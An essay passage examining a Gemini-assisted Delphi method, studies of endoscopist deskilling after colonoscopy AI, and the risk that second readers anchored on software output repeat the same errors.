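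In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (August 2025), Speed and Metwally proposed adding Google's Gemini to the Delphi process. Gemini summarises evidence from sources that the facilitator has approved and answers the questionnaire. Some Delphi panels have had more than 100 experts, but Speed and Metwally argue that six senior experts are enough because Gemini takes over much of the reading. They also used a single round. The experts explain every answer, and the facilitator uses the explanations to judge how far the experts agree.

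Speed and Metwally tested the proposal in three stages. In the first, they asked Gemini to reproduce 40 conclusions from six published expert statements. It fully matched 38, although the paper elsewhere gives the result as 84% of 32. They told Gemini to use only evidence from before each statement. But a model can't set aside what it learned in training, and Gemini's training data may have included the statements, which were published between 2012 and 2024.

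In the second stage, six sleep specialists and Gemini separately answered 20 questions about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a question about a newer type of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. The questions came from one of the published statements, so Gemini may have had the same advantage.

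The third stage applied the method to sports training. A panel of six agreed on 132 of 143 statements about endurance running, and another six reached some grade of consensus on all 159 about strength training. But consensus on 94 of those 159 was "conditional", meaning the experts gave different scores and the facilitator decided their reasons were compatible. The facilitator had also written the questionnaires with Gemini's help. No panel worked without Gemini for comparison, so we can't tell whether it improved anything. Speed and Metwally worked for Google, which funded the study.

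An AI summary shown before the first round would largely defeat the method's purpose if it gave conclusions or figures. A plain list of studies would do less harm, but every panellist would still miss whatever the list left out. Speed and Metwally avoided these problems in the insomnia test, where the specialists did not see Gemini's answers. But their proposal is also meant to save experts the work of finding and summarising the evidence, and experts who skip that work have to rely on the summary. It would be safer for them to answer alone first, then see Gemini's answer and sources before a second round. The hybrid method would then need to bring back the second round, which would make it slower.

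Only the facilitator sees every answer and could notice that several panellists have given the same unusual reason. A facilitator who hopes for consensus may welcome the agreement instead of investigating it. Panellists usually answer without supervision, so some will consult a chatbot whatever the rules are. Disclosure would be more useful here than in most trials, because the facilitator could ask who had used which model and check whether those panellists' answers were closer together than the rest.

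### Doctors who get out of practice

Answering before consulting an AI model protects an expert's judgment only if she can still answer well alone. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken this ability comes from endoscopists, who pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on.

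Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI software before and after its introduction. In the three months before, 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 examinations found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. With the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their unaided rate before its introduction, though that difference could be chance.

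Something other than the software may have caused the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists then did nearly twice as many examinations as before. They may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the rate might vary with the season. But the later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should if anything have risen. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

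Three months also seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so they may only have stopped searching as hard. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. The researchers thought this was safe only if hospitals made sure that doctors could still do the job without the tool.

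A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. For the six experienced endoscopists, the figure fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. These results are consistent with a small loss, but probably not one as large as in Poland. However, the trial did not count growths under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

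The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. This is only partly reassuring, because an expert most needs to be able to check a model while she is using it.

A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection did not decline. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the endoscopists found invasive cancers more than twice as often when the software was off, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. According to the letter, the two patient groups were well matched, but the study was observational, so higher-risk patients may still have been more likely to be examined without AI.

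Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practice with the AI turned off, and that separate records be kept of how well they do with and without it. This is medicine's nearest counterpart to cross-examination, since it tests what the doctor can do alone. The method works for endoscopists because a laboratory can confirm which growths are adenomas and a hospital can count them. A patient whose adenoma was missed would probably not know for years, but the hospital could see the doctor's detection rate fall within months. Nobody keeps a similar record for an accountant who estimates lost profits or a scientist who reviews papers.

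### A second opinion on the same output

Hospitals also guard against one doctor's mistake by asking a second doctor. Suppose software finds nothing on a scan, a radiologist agrees, and the hospital sends the scan to a second radiologist along with the software's result. If the software missed a tumour, both doctors start from the same wrong answer. The patient can't know this and will probably be reassured by their agreement. Going to another hospital may not help if it uses the same product. Researchers don't seem to have directly tested second readings in which both doctors see the software's result, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect both to miss some of the same tumours.

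Even before AI, second opinions were often not fully independent, because the second doctor could read the first one's report. The Oregon court objected to the second firearms examiner for the same reason. A hospital can keep the first report and the software's result from influencing the second doctor by sending only the original scan and the patient's history, and having the doctor write down a view before opening either one. A third doctor can settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues found that people and AI do better when they judge separately, which supports having the doctor judge first.

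Few hospitals could afford to do this for every scan. It is probably most worthwhile when both the software and the first doctor have found nothing, because a false alarm usually leads to further tests that can correct it, whereas a patient whose scan is judged clear goes home.
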